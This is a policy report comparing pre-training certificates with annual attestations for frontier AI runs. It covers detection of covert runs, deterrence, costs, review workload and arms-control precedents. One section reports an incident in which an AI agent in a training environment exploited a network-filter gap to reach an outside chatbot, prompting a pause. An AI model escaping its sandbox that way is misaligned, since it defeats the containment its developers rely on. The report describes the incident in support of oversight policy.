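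Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, searching for hidden sites will become impractical before monitoring known sites does. A smaller site has fewer employees, uses less power and looks more like an ordinary building. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, since only a few companies make the chips. Officials would not learn from either a certificate or an attestation that a chip had gone missing on the way, unless its buyer also had to report where it was.

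Parshall is more optimistic about searching, at least in the United States, where the authority could trust the electricity data. A cluster of 16 H100 chips uses about as much power as 20 homes and runs day and night, so one with its own electricity meter would be easy to find. A cluster inside a building that already uses a lot of power is much harder to see. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could conceal one, and calculates how many random inspections officials would need to find at least one cluster in a covert run within two years, with 95% probability:

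| Size of covert run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | About 270 |

Larger runs take fewer inspections to find because they need more hiding places. The calculation assumes that inspectors never overlook a cluster they visit. If the developer hides the clusters in very large buildings, the number of inspections needed rises to about 6,700 for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about 40,000 for one of 10^25 FLOP. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Random inspections would therefore be a reasonable way to look for a hidden run the size of HM-7, but a poor way to enforce Halden's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

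Finding one small cluster would not prove much by itself. MIRI's draft treaty lets people own clusters just below this size without registering them, so an inspector would still have to show that the chips were part of a larger run. A register of certified runs would help. If the chips had spent months exchanging data with a hundred similar clusters and no certificate mentioned them, the inspector would have good reason to suspect a covert run.

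Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters as ways to verify both declared and undeclared runs. They also suggest that EU developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. That would also be a good time for a certificate, because the company's plans would already be in writing.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes requires special monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly checked facility that can run tests without revealing secrets. They think satellites and spies can show one country the rough scale of another's data centers and power supply, but very little about the computations inside. A country that found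 a large foreign data center this way would still need the other country's cooperation to learn whether anyone was training a model there.

MIRI, in a summary of Scher and Thiergart's work, argues that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with current technology. Baker and colleagues say much the same about interviews and whistleblower programs. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and insiders, who both benefit from a clear declaration to check.

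### What would deter a developer?

A developer decides whether to cheat by weighing what it expects to gain against the risk. Parshall uses a standard result from the mathematics of inspections, in which cheating pays if

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a developer gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. With the figures assumed above, that chance is 27% without a register and 62% with one, so a developer would cheat only if there were no register.

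This formula assumes that a developer loses the whole gain if it gets caught. That is a fair approximation when officials stop a run early, although the developer may still have a partly trained model. After the run ends, the developer has a finished model, which it may already have copied or put to use. If it keeps the whole gain and only pays the penalty, cheating pays unless the chance of being caught is greater than the gain divided by the penalty. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is then much higher:

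| Size of penalty | If officials stop the run | If they catch it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain | 67% | Detection can't deter it |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| Twice the gain | 33% | 50% |
| Ten times the gain | 9% | 10% |

Most real cases would fall between the last two columns, since a court could order the company to delete the model or stop selling it. But early interruption has the advantage when penalties are modest. SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation, 10% of the cost of training, could not deter a developer that expected to keep the finished model, even if it was certain to be caught, because it presumably expected the model to be worth more than it cost.

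A signed attestation can make up some of the difference, because an officer who signs a false one may go to prison, even if the company keeps the model. A chief executive who would accept a fine as a business expense might well refuse to sign a false statement.

There is also more time to discover a run after it ends. The power signal stops, but employees remember what they worked on, and invoices and copies of the model remain. Suppose 100 people know about a covert run and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 23% during a 96-day run and 95% within three years. If only 20 people know, it is 5% during the run and 45% within three years. These figures are invented, and people who agree to keep a secret do not act independently, so the real chances could be much lower. Still, a longer period gives insiders more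 opportunity to report the run.

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. But a covert project would choose a smaller, more loyal group, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed.

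They also explain how a declaration can turn an employee into a useful witness. Employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, all for the same length of time so that nobody stood out by staying longer. There, they could read their employer's declarations about their own work. An employee who didn't know that a project was illegal might still notice that the declaration was wrong.

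At Halden, an engineer who spent the spring training a model at the subsidiary's data center could read "They carried out no other run" the following February and know that it was false. With a register of certificates, the same engineer could have noticed in April that the project was missing from the register, while officials still had time to stop the training. A treaty that required both documents would let the engineer spot the violation at either point.

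The internal sign-offs behind an attestation also require more people at the company to state whether it complied. The chief executive must either tell the head of the subsidiary's team about the covert run or hide it from that person too. Someone who signed in good faith and later learned the truth would have a strong reason to be the first to talk to investigators.

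## What would each system cost developers and reviewers?

Developers have to prepare filings that disclose company information, and they may have to wait while officials review them. Authorization before a run causes most of the waiting and exposes the more valuable secrets. Attestation probably takes more work to prepare, because the officer has to vouch for the whole company. Officials review a certificate for each run but an attestation for each company, so their workload depends on the number of runs and companies.

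### Preparing the filing

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports on AI training. It estimated in the Federal Register that the reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were large enough to report. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter. BIS gave no cost in dollars, but at an assumed rate of $150 an hour for lawyers and engineers, each company would spend about $50,000 a year.

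BIS planned to collect the reports through its existing program of industry surveys. A 2025 Federal Register notice about that program estimates 8 to 14 hours per response, so BIS expected an AI developer's quarterly answers to take at least six times as long as an ordinary survey. The notice also lists the annual cost to the public as zero, which evidently excludes what companies pay their own staff.

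The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still objected in October 2024, arguing that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asking for annual ones. Annual reports would cut the number of filings by three quarters but the work by less, since a company has to keep the same chip logs either way.

The 83 hours are a reasonable first guess for a pre-run certificate, which requires similar information, all of it already held by the company. That figure is probably too low for an attestation that no other runs took place, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some idea of by how much.

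Besides the officers' certifications, that act requires management to assess the company's internal controls every year. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that this would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, a professional association, 217 companies reported spending an average of $4.4 million in the first year, including about $1.3 million on auditors. The two figures are not directly comparable because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion. Costs fell later, but much of the first-year spending went into documenting and testing controls, and a developer would have to do the same with its chip logs before an officer could safely sign.

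Halden could afford this. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, Halden's 30,000 chips cost about $720 million a year, and $4.4 million is 0.6% of that.

Annual attestation would be harder for smaller companies. Suppose a treaty requires it from every company with more than 800 chips. Renting 800 chips costs about $19 million a year. Even if the company's controls cost a tenth of the Sarbanes-Oxley average, they would add more than 2% to its chip bill. If it had never trained a large model, it would file nothing under a certificate system. A treaty could reduce the difference by letting a company with few chips support a nil declaration with its rental invoices and a short summary of its logs.

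### Thirty idle days

Suppose Halden has its chips and staff ready for HM-7, then has to wait 30 days for permission, during which the chips could have run for 21.6 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour used in the earlier examples, the delay costs about $43 million. It costs $59 million at $2.74, and $76 million at $3.53, the median advertised price in the EconoTimes report. Prices may have fallen since October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

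Whatever the price, 30 idle days cost about 31% as much as the chips for the run itself, which come to $190 million at $2.74. The share depends only on how long the wait is compared with the run:

| Cluster | Length of run | Cost of 30 idle days | Compared with the run's chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 chips | 96 days | $59 million | 31% |
| 100,000 chips | 29 days | $197 million | 104% |
| About 410,000 chips | 7 days | $815 million | 430% |

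A fixed waiting period is therefore most expensive, relative to the run, for the companies with the largest clusters. Their runs are also the hardest to stop in time.

But a company that knows the review period can file earlier. Under a 30-day rule, Halden's late filing for HM-7 would delay the start by nine days and cost about $18 million. If Halden had filed on 30 January, it would have lost nothing, because the review would have run alongside the final preparations. It could also use the chips to serve customers or run small experiments while it waited. The $59 million is a worst case, in which a company files on the day it could have started and has no other use for its chips.

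Overlap is harder once a run is under way. If a fault means Halden needs consent to move HM-7 to another data center, a week's wait costs $14 million, and Halden could not have filed earlier because it did not foresee the move. Officials should therefore answer requests for amendments within a few days, even if they take a month over new runs.

Delay can also put developers at a competitive disadvantage. MIRI cites a rate of progress at which the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so a rival that starts 30 days later needs about 9% less compute to match the same model. No developer falls behind the others if they all wait 30 days, but if only the treaty's members wait, developers elsewhere gain a little each time.

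Attestation involves no waiting, but a company may discover after a run that it broke the rules. If a court then orders Halden to delete HM-7, the company loses the $190 million it spent, whereas a refusal beforehand would have cost it little more than the price of filing. For a company unsure how officials will interpret the rules, advance approval works like insurance. If the review leaves the company idle for nine days, at a cost of $18 million, approval is worthwhile if it removes at least a 9% chance of losing the run. If the review overlaps with planning, almost any risk would justify seeking approval. This assumes that officials cannot later withdraw an approval they gave on accurate information.

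### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Developers already interrupt training without any treaty. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the company's latest pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, which would make the full halt about six days instead of 11. It was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expected more.

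The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an AI agent in a training environment had exploited a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training, evaluation and any use of the models that involved tools, but ChatGPT and its other public services kept running.

OpenAI does not seem to have given a cost for the pause. At Halden's scale, 11 idle days would cost about $22 million, and a company with customers could recover some of that by lending them the chips. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI also decided to start a new run with more safeguards instead of resuming the affected one, which was probably more expensive than the pause. If Halden abandoned HM-7 after 40 days, it would lose about $79 million of chip time, considerably more than it would lose by waiting 30 days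 at the start.

An official could not have found the gap in the network filters by reading a certificate with the compute budget, dates and purpose. To find it before the run, a reviewer would have had to test the training environment, which takes far more work than 83 hours of paperwork and might still miss the problem.

### How many filings would officials have to read?

The workload depends mostly on the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will exceed various amounts of training compute. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs. Their published totals are cumulative, so subtracting each year's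 total from the next gives the number of new models:

| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 |

These figures come from the median forecasts. In the high case, there would be 105 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone. When Kumar and Manning applied the same method to 2020–2023, the actual counts always fell within their ranges, but the ranges were wide and the method used data from those same years.

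An authority would receive more filings than there are released models, because companies abandon some runs, keep some models for internal use, and retrain others enough to need a new certificate. Kumar and Manning also used a database of notable models, so their medians are more likely too low than too high. If each released model accounts for three filings, a worldwide authority would receive about 120 in 2027 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or 69 with one of 10^26.

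To answer each one within 30 days, it would need enough staff for busy months. With 120 filings a year, about 10 arrive in an average 30-day period, but if they arrive at random, the authority should prepare for 15. Assume that a reviewer can spend 1,500 hours a year on filings. A basic check of the arithmetic, dates and site might take 80 hours, and a full review of the code, data and security might take 1,000:

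| | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Filings in 2027 | 120 | 69 |
| Filings in a busy 30 days | 15 | 10 |
| Reviewers for basic checks | 10 | 7 |
| Reviewers for full reviews | 120 | 80 |

The hours per filing are guesses, but the depth of the review clearly affects the workload more than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. That would not hold for a much lower threshold, which would cover many more models. By the end of 2023, the database held 54 models above 10^23 FLOP and only four above 10^25, and it probably missed many of the smaller ones.

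Even 120 reviewers, at $250,000 a year each, would cost $30 million a year, about half the cost of leaving Halden's cluster idle for one month. Developers would therefore benefit from paying a filing fee if the money bought faster decisions. A fee of $250,000 per filing would cover the whole staff and add 0.13% to HM-7's chip cost. The harder problem may be finding 120 people who can review frontier training code and don't already work for the companies that write it.

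Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could set lighter requirements for lower-risk models, hire more staff or narrow the rules. They also examine a threshold that rises with the largest model. Their median forecast is that only 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest so far, with the number staying steady until 2028. That would make staffing easy to plan. But as the largest model grew, runs of a size that once needed approval would no longer need it, so such a threshold makes little sense if the danger depends on absolute compute.

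Attestations would be easier to staff. If 15 companies with large runs each need 500 hours of checking, and 300 smaller ones each send a nil declaration that takes 10 hours to check, seven reviewers would be enough. The attestations all arrive at the end of January, but officials can spread the work over the year because no company is waiting for an answer. They can also check a random sample in depth. However, the seven reviewers would only compare documents. Either system would also need inspectors to find out whether the logs match the chips.

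### What a filing gives away

The authority receives Halden's certificate for HM-7 in February 2027 and Halden's attestation almost a year later. By the time the attestation arrives, the model is probably on sale, and rivals can estimate much of what the certificate contained. In February, though, a rival that learned the training run's expected end date could bring forward its own release. Belfield thinks companies will raise this concern.

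Some other items are sensitive no matter when a company files them. A description of the training data might reveal an exclusive deal with a publisher or help copyright owners sue. Details of security measures could show an attacker where to look for weaknesses. Belfield considers a cluster's location less sensitive, because very large sites are increasingly obvious from their size and power supply.

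An attestation contains older information but much more of it, because the records behind it cover everything Halden's chips did, including unsuccessful research and work for customers. Officials who only compare summary totals see little of this, but an auditor checking whether the list is complete could learn a great deal about the company's business.

BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The law barred BIS from publishing the reports unless the President decided that secrecy would harm national defense. That would protect companies from disclosure to rivals, but a register of the date, place and security arrangements of every frontier run would still attract spies. This is another reason to keep the most sensitive material at the developer's site.

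*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating AI models much as the United States regulates new types of aircraft, is more optimistic about protecting secrets. It points out that the Federal Aviation Administration receives detailed aircraft designs worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that thieves do not regularly steal them. The comparison is not close, however, because someone who stole an aircraft design would still need a factory to use it, while a stolen model's weights can be run with only some chips.

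According to the same proposal, filing before a run could make secrets safer, because an authority that approves runs can insist on better security before the weights exist. Once training ends, the weights are a file that someone can copy, and anyone with a copy of HM-7 has saved the $190 million it cost to train. With an annual attestation, officials might learn of weak security months after a theft.

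### Acting before or after harm

Economists have long studied whether governments should control a dangerous activity in advance or punish people when it goes wrong. The standard treatment, Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compares safety rules with lawsuits using four considerations. Lawsuits work better if companies know more than officials about the risks, and they cost less to run because courts act only when harm occurs. Rules set in advance work better if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or could escape being sued.

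A developer's limited assets and its chance of escaping responsibility can greatly weaken its incentive to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society should want it, because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But a company with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than that. If it also has only a 50% chance of being held responsible, the precaution saves it just $2.5 million in expected losses, so it will not take the precaution. Raising the fine makes no difference, because the company could not pay more.

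Shavell's four considerations favor different approaches to AI training. The developer knows far more than any official about what a model might do, which is a reason to let the developer judge safety and to punish failures. But officials' ignorance is a weaker objection to a certificate limited to chips, dates and a compute budget, because they can check those. The possible harm from a very capable model could easily exceed a company's assets, which favors acting early.

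Unlike a lawsuit, an attestation is checked by officials every year, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The threat of prison for a false signature also helps when a company has too few assets to pay damages, because its officers can be imprisoned even if it is bankrupt.

Later work treats the two approaches as complements. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson studied companies that are unsure how strictly a court will judge them. These companies may take too little care, and a rule set in advance can correct this. They found that the rule should be less strict than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits also makes companies take care. By the same reasoning, if a treaty had real penalties for false attestations, the review before each run could be fairly light.

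### The case for and against approval

*Certified Safe* proposes more than a light review. Before training, a developer would need an authorization covering the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will develop, and checks on safety and security. Officials would monitor the run and agree on tests that the model would have to pass before release.

According to the proposal, AI suits this approach because developers already work in clear stages, tolerance for large-scale harm is low, and officials otherwise know much less than companies. The proposal also relies on a high threshold to keep the number of covered models small. That was plausible in August 2024, when the proposal appeared and no model had passed 10^26 FLOP. It is less plausible given Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 such models by the end of 2028, though 34 new models a year is still manageable.

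In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful that the approach of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would work for frontier models. A drug is a fixed substance that a company can test, but it is hard to say where one AI model ends and another begins. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, and some could spread far beyond the original user. Many companies also contribute to a finished AI product. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule approval out, but they would first learn from lighter regulation and improve testing methods.

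Most of these problems concern judging a model's safety, as do the objections to SB 1047's pre-training certificate. *Certified Safe* itself lists reliable tests among the unsolved challenges. Carpenter and Ezell's first objection also applies to an authority that approves only a run's size, place and timing, because the authority still needs a definition of the run.

The history of drug approval also shows that waiting times can grow. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 law gave the agency 60 days to refuse a drug, a 1962 law extended this to 180 days, and reviews now take six to 10 months. If the 30-day wait for a training run also grew to 180 days, Halden's idle chips would cost up to $355 million, almost twice as much as training HM-7.

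### Thirty days and an annual report

The system for drug trials is faster than the one for drug sales, and it combines review before the start with reporting afterwards. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company submits its plan to the FDA and signs a commitment not to begin until the plan takes effect. That happens automatically after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The agency can also impose a hold while the trial is running. Within 60 days of each anniversary of the start date, the company reports what it learned and what it plans to do next.

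The FDA's rules for changes to drug trials would be useful for AI. A company can usually start a new trial under an existing plan once it has sent the details to the FDA and an independent ethics board has approved them, without another 30-day wait. If patients need immediate protection, the company can change a trial first and tell the agency afterwards. A similar rule could let Halden move a run immediately if a security threat required it, then report the move.

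The annual report covers only the drug in the plan. It does not require the company to state that it tested nothing else on anyone, so it is more like a progress update on a pre-run certificate than like Halden's attestation. Drug regulators can manage without that statement partly because a company must eventually show them its trials in order to sell a drug. An AI developer can use a secretly trained model without ever showing it to a regulator.

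### Would approval favor large companies, or become a formality?

Critics of approval argue that newcomers lack the lawyers and contacts that established companies can use to get through it. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) warned that reporting could burden open-source projects and that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models.

The paperwork is unlikely to keep newcomers out. Renting chips for the smallest run that needs a certificate, at 10^25 FLOP, costs about $19 million, and 83 hours of preparation at $150 an hour would add less than 0.1%. Waiting is a more serious problem. A large company can use its chips to serve customers during a review, but a startup that has rented a cluster for a single run pays for every idle day. If the startup knows the date by which it will have an answer, it can start the rental after that.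 A firm deadline therefore helps small developers more than large ones, and small developers suffer most when an authority can keep extending its review. Omaar's complaint about missed models applies equally to attestations with a compute threshold.

Others worry that tacit approval will become a formality, with overworked officials letting every filing through. Under the 1938 US drug law, a new drug was approved automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The drug was still unapproved when doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. The law gave Kelsey enough power to hold the drug back, but it relied on her persistence to do so. In 1962, Congress replaced tacit approval with a requirement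 for explicit approval.

An AI authority could make its silence on a filing more meaningful by choosing filings at random for full review. If it fully reviewed one in five and gave the rest a basic check, it would need about 32 reviewers at the 10^25 threshold instead of 120. Halden would not know in advance whether HM-7 would get a full review, so its officer would have to sign as if someone were going to read the whole file. A certificate that nobody reads closely still gives inspectors an entry in the register.

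## What do arms-control treaties that use both timings show?

Several arms-control agreements require filings both before and after an activity, so governments have decades of experience with the combination. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare what their chemical plants will do next year and what they did last year. Iran has disputed since 2007 how early a state must report a new nuclear plant to inspectors. Under a code on ballistic missiles, states announce each launch beforehand and also report once a year. In all three cases, states submit the filings and collect the information they need from their companies.

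### Forecasts and records under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows peaceful work with chemicals that could become weapons. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 contains mostly weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. States send their declarations to the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

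The deadlines below come from the treaty text published by the OPCW and from FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the Schedule 2 rules on the website of the Federation of American Scientists:

| Filing | Schedule 1 facilities | Schedule 2 plants |
|---|---|---|
| New facility | 180 days before it operates | With the yearly forecast |
| Forecast for the coming year | 90 days before the year begins | 60 days before the year begins |
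| Activity planned after the forecast | 180 days before, if it changes the facility | 5 days before it begins |
| Transfer to another country | 30 days before, from both countries | In the yearly record |
| Record of the past year | 90 days after the year ends | 90 days after the year ends |

The treaty requires earlier notice for more dangerous chemicals. It also makes exceptions for small and urgent cases. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medicine or research does not have to file anything. A hospital can receive up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical tests, without the 30-day wait if both countries give notice by the time of the transfer.

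A Schedule 2 forecast gives the plant's exact location, how much of the chemical it expects to produce, process or consume, and during which periods. It also gives the purpose, in a much stricter form than Halden's certificate does. The state has to say whether the chemical is for use on site, domestic sale, direct export or something else, and add details such as the type of product or the countries involved. An inspector can compare those answers with shipping records, which would be hard to do with a stated purpose like "to pre-train a general-purpose language model."

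A plant site must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the coming one. A site that exceeded the threshold in 2025 and then stopped production would therefore stay on the list through 2028. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer on the authority's list for three years after its last large run, longer than the seven quarters in the US Commerce Department's proposal. It would still miss a developer that had never declared a large run.

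These filings are notifications. The OPCW cannot refuse a plant permission to make a Schedule 2 chemical, and a state approves its own Schedule 1 facilities. The Convention does require authorization for one activity, the conversion of a former weapons factory to peaceful production. All the member states together had to approve the conversion, and the owner had to submit detailed plans at least 180 days before work started. The plans took effect by tacit approval if no member of the OPCW's Executive Council objected. For the next ten years, inspectors could enter at any time and the state had to report every year. The drafters evidently required permission only for a few facilities with a dangerous history and used notification for the rest of the chemical industry.

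Inspectors then use both filings. They can visit a Schedule 2 site that handles about ten times the amount that triggers a declaration. They must give 48 hours' notice, and can stay for up to 96 hours and visit at most twice a year. They check production records against the declarations and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Because the forecast shows when a plant is expected to run, they can time a visit to see it operating.

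If a treaty applied the Schedule 2 calendar to HM-7, and Halden had decided on the run by the autumn of 2026, the run would appear in a forecast due at the start of November, four months before training. If Halden decided only in January 2027, it would have to declare the run separately by 24 February, five days before the start. The record of the run would be due on 30 March 2028, almost ten months after training ended. Five days would give officials enough time to register the run but far too little to review its training plan.

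For AI, regulators would probably rely mainly on the five-day filing. Guidance from the UK government (2025) acknowledges that chemical companies may find it "extremely difficult" to provide details for the year ahead, and tells them to file again if their activity differs substantially. Those companies at least know their orders and the capacity of their reactors, whereas an AI developer may not know in November which experiments will justify a large run in June. Its yearly forecast would therefore be vague or soon out of date.

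The same guidance requires a site that expects no declarable activity to state categorically that it does not intend to exceed the thresholds. Neither of Halden's documents contains this kind of nil declaration about the future. Like any statement of intention, the declaration is hard to disprove, but it has a fixed due date, and a company that signed one in November could not easily explain a large run it was already preparing.

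### Are states more punctual when they file in advance?

The OPCW publishes how many states meet each deadline. The figures below come from OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) and from OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026):

| Declaration | On time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Past activities in 2023 | 68 of 88 states | 77% |
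| Past activities in 2024 | 69 of 90 | 77% |
| Anticipated in 2025, Schedules 2 and 3 | 37 of 39 | 95% |
| Anticipated in 2026, Schedules 2 and 3 | 35 of 37 | 95% |
| Anticipated in 2025, Schedule 1 | 21 of 23 | 91% |
| Anticipated in 2026, Schedule 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% |

Far more states have to file records than forecasts, so a better on-time rate for forecasts doesn't show that states are more punctual about plans. Only countries with declarable plants or facilities file forecasts, and most of those countries have large chemical industries and experienced officials. Records also come from countries that have only imports or exports to report, or a few ordinary chemical factories.

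The OPCW's lists of filing dates allow a fairer comparison. The 37 states that filed forecasts for Schedules 2 and 3 in 2026 all filed records for 2024 as well. Of these, 34 (92%) filed their records on time, one fewer than filed their forecasts on time (95%). Of the other 53 states that filed records, 35 (66%) were on time. Almost all of the gap in punctuality between forecasts and records therefore comes from differences in which states filed them.

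The late filers among the 37 were not very late. Belgium filed its records one day late, Singapore four days late and Denmark 16 days late. Belgium also filed its forecast four days late, and Türkiye filed its forecast three days late. In the other group, Kuwait filed its 2024 records on 30 March 2026, 364 days late.

Punctuality has also changed a great deal while the deadline stayed the same. In November 2007, the OPCW's Executive Council urged members to file on time. The OPCW counted 47 states that were late with their records for that year. Its staff have since sent reminders and trained national officials. Only eight states were late for 2018. The number rose to 28 for 2019, whose records were due in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The reminders and training probably helped, though the counts alone can't prove it.

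The percentages make states look more punctual than they are, for two reasons. The OPCW counts a state as on time if it submits any part of its declaration before the deadline, even if the rest comes later. The rate also covers only states that have filed, so it falls as late states report. In the June 2025 edition of OPCW's *Status Report*, 69 of 83 states had filed their 2024 records on time, or 83%. Ten months later, 90 states had filed, and the same 69 made up 77%. For 2025, 66 states met the deadline, but the final percentage will depend on how many more file.

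None of these figures measures concealment, because the total leaves out states that never file. The OPCW cannot be sure whether a state that files nothing has anything to declare, because nil declarations, which confirm that there is nothing to report, are voluntary. In 2024 it had to write to eight states that had reported activities the year before and then sent nothing, to ask whether they still had any. It wrote to eight states for the same reason in 2025. An AI authority that made nil declarations compulsory would know immediately which companies had failed to file and could contact them.

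A state that files on time may still not tell the truth. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons program, but the OPCW spent the following years finding gaps in that declaration. Iran filed all its chemical forecasts for 2026 before their deadlines, in the same autumn that it was keeping nuclear inspectors out of its enrichment sites.

### Code 3.1 and the plant near Qom

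The nuclear dispute began over a deadline. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The agreement sets out principles, and a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, contains the technical details. Code 3.1 of that document sets the deadline for a state to give the agency design information about a new nuclear facility, which inspectors need to plan their monitoring.

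Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, explains how the deadline changed. Under the 1976 version, a state normally had to report a facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so it could dig the tunnels and install the machines in secret without breaking the rule. The agency found that 180 days gave it too little time to prepare. In the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, it asked states to accept a stricter version that required them to report a facility as soon as they decided to build it.

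Iran was slow to agree. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges would raise the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. No uranium had arrived there, so the secret construction did not in itself breach the old rule. Iran accepted the new version of the rule in February 2003 through an exchange of letters. In March 2007 it announced that it was suspending the new version and returning to the old one.

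On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". Iran expected it to start operating in 2011, so whether Iran had broken the rules depended on which version applied:

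| Version of Code 3.1 | When Iran had to report the plant | Was building it in secret a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 days before uranium arrived, so probably in 2010 or 2011 | No |
| Modified | When Iran decided to build it | Yes |

If the original version applied, Iran had reported the plant more than a year early. If the modified version applied, it was years late.

Iran argued that the change was not binding because its parliament had never ratified it. Acton considers this absurd, since the parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either, and Iran regularly agreed to other changes without asking parliament, for example as the Natanz plant grew. The agency had already responded in May 2007 that a state cannot modify these arrangements alone, and that the safeguards agreement has no procedure for suspending them. On 30 September 2009, the agency's director general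 confirmed that Iran had violated its obligations.

The dates were also disputed. The United States claimed that Iran had started building before March 2007, a period when even Iran accepted that the stricter rule applied. Iran told the agency that it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007. In November 2009 the agency reported that satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The images counted against Iran's account, but they could not show when Iran decided to put centrifuges in the tunnel.

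Any deadline that depends on a decision has this weakness. Suppose an AI treaty required a certificate as soon as a company decided on a large run, which is close to Erben and colleagues' proposal for notice when resources are committed. Halden could claim that HM-7 was only an idea until the week before it began. Officials would then have to look for the equivalent of the tunnel, such as a reservation of 30,000 chips or a contract for training data. A rule that listed such events and made the certificate due on the earliest of them would reduce disputes.

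The stricter rule still has a big advantage, because it makes early evidence usable. If an intelligence service discovered a half-built plant, the discovery showed nothing illegal under the 180-day version but suggested a violation under the modified version, while the plant was still empty. The register of training runs in the detection model above works in the same way, though the gain is a few weeks or months rather than years.

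### Declared plants that inspectors cannot enter

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed to apply the modified Code 3.1 again. It stopped doing so in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. The rule also covers changes to existing plants, which led to another dispute in 2023 over the Fordow plant near Qom. In a report quoted by Crisis Group, the agency complained that Iran had made a "substantial change" to how Fordow produced highly enriched uranium without telling it in advance. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the report incorrect.

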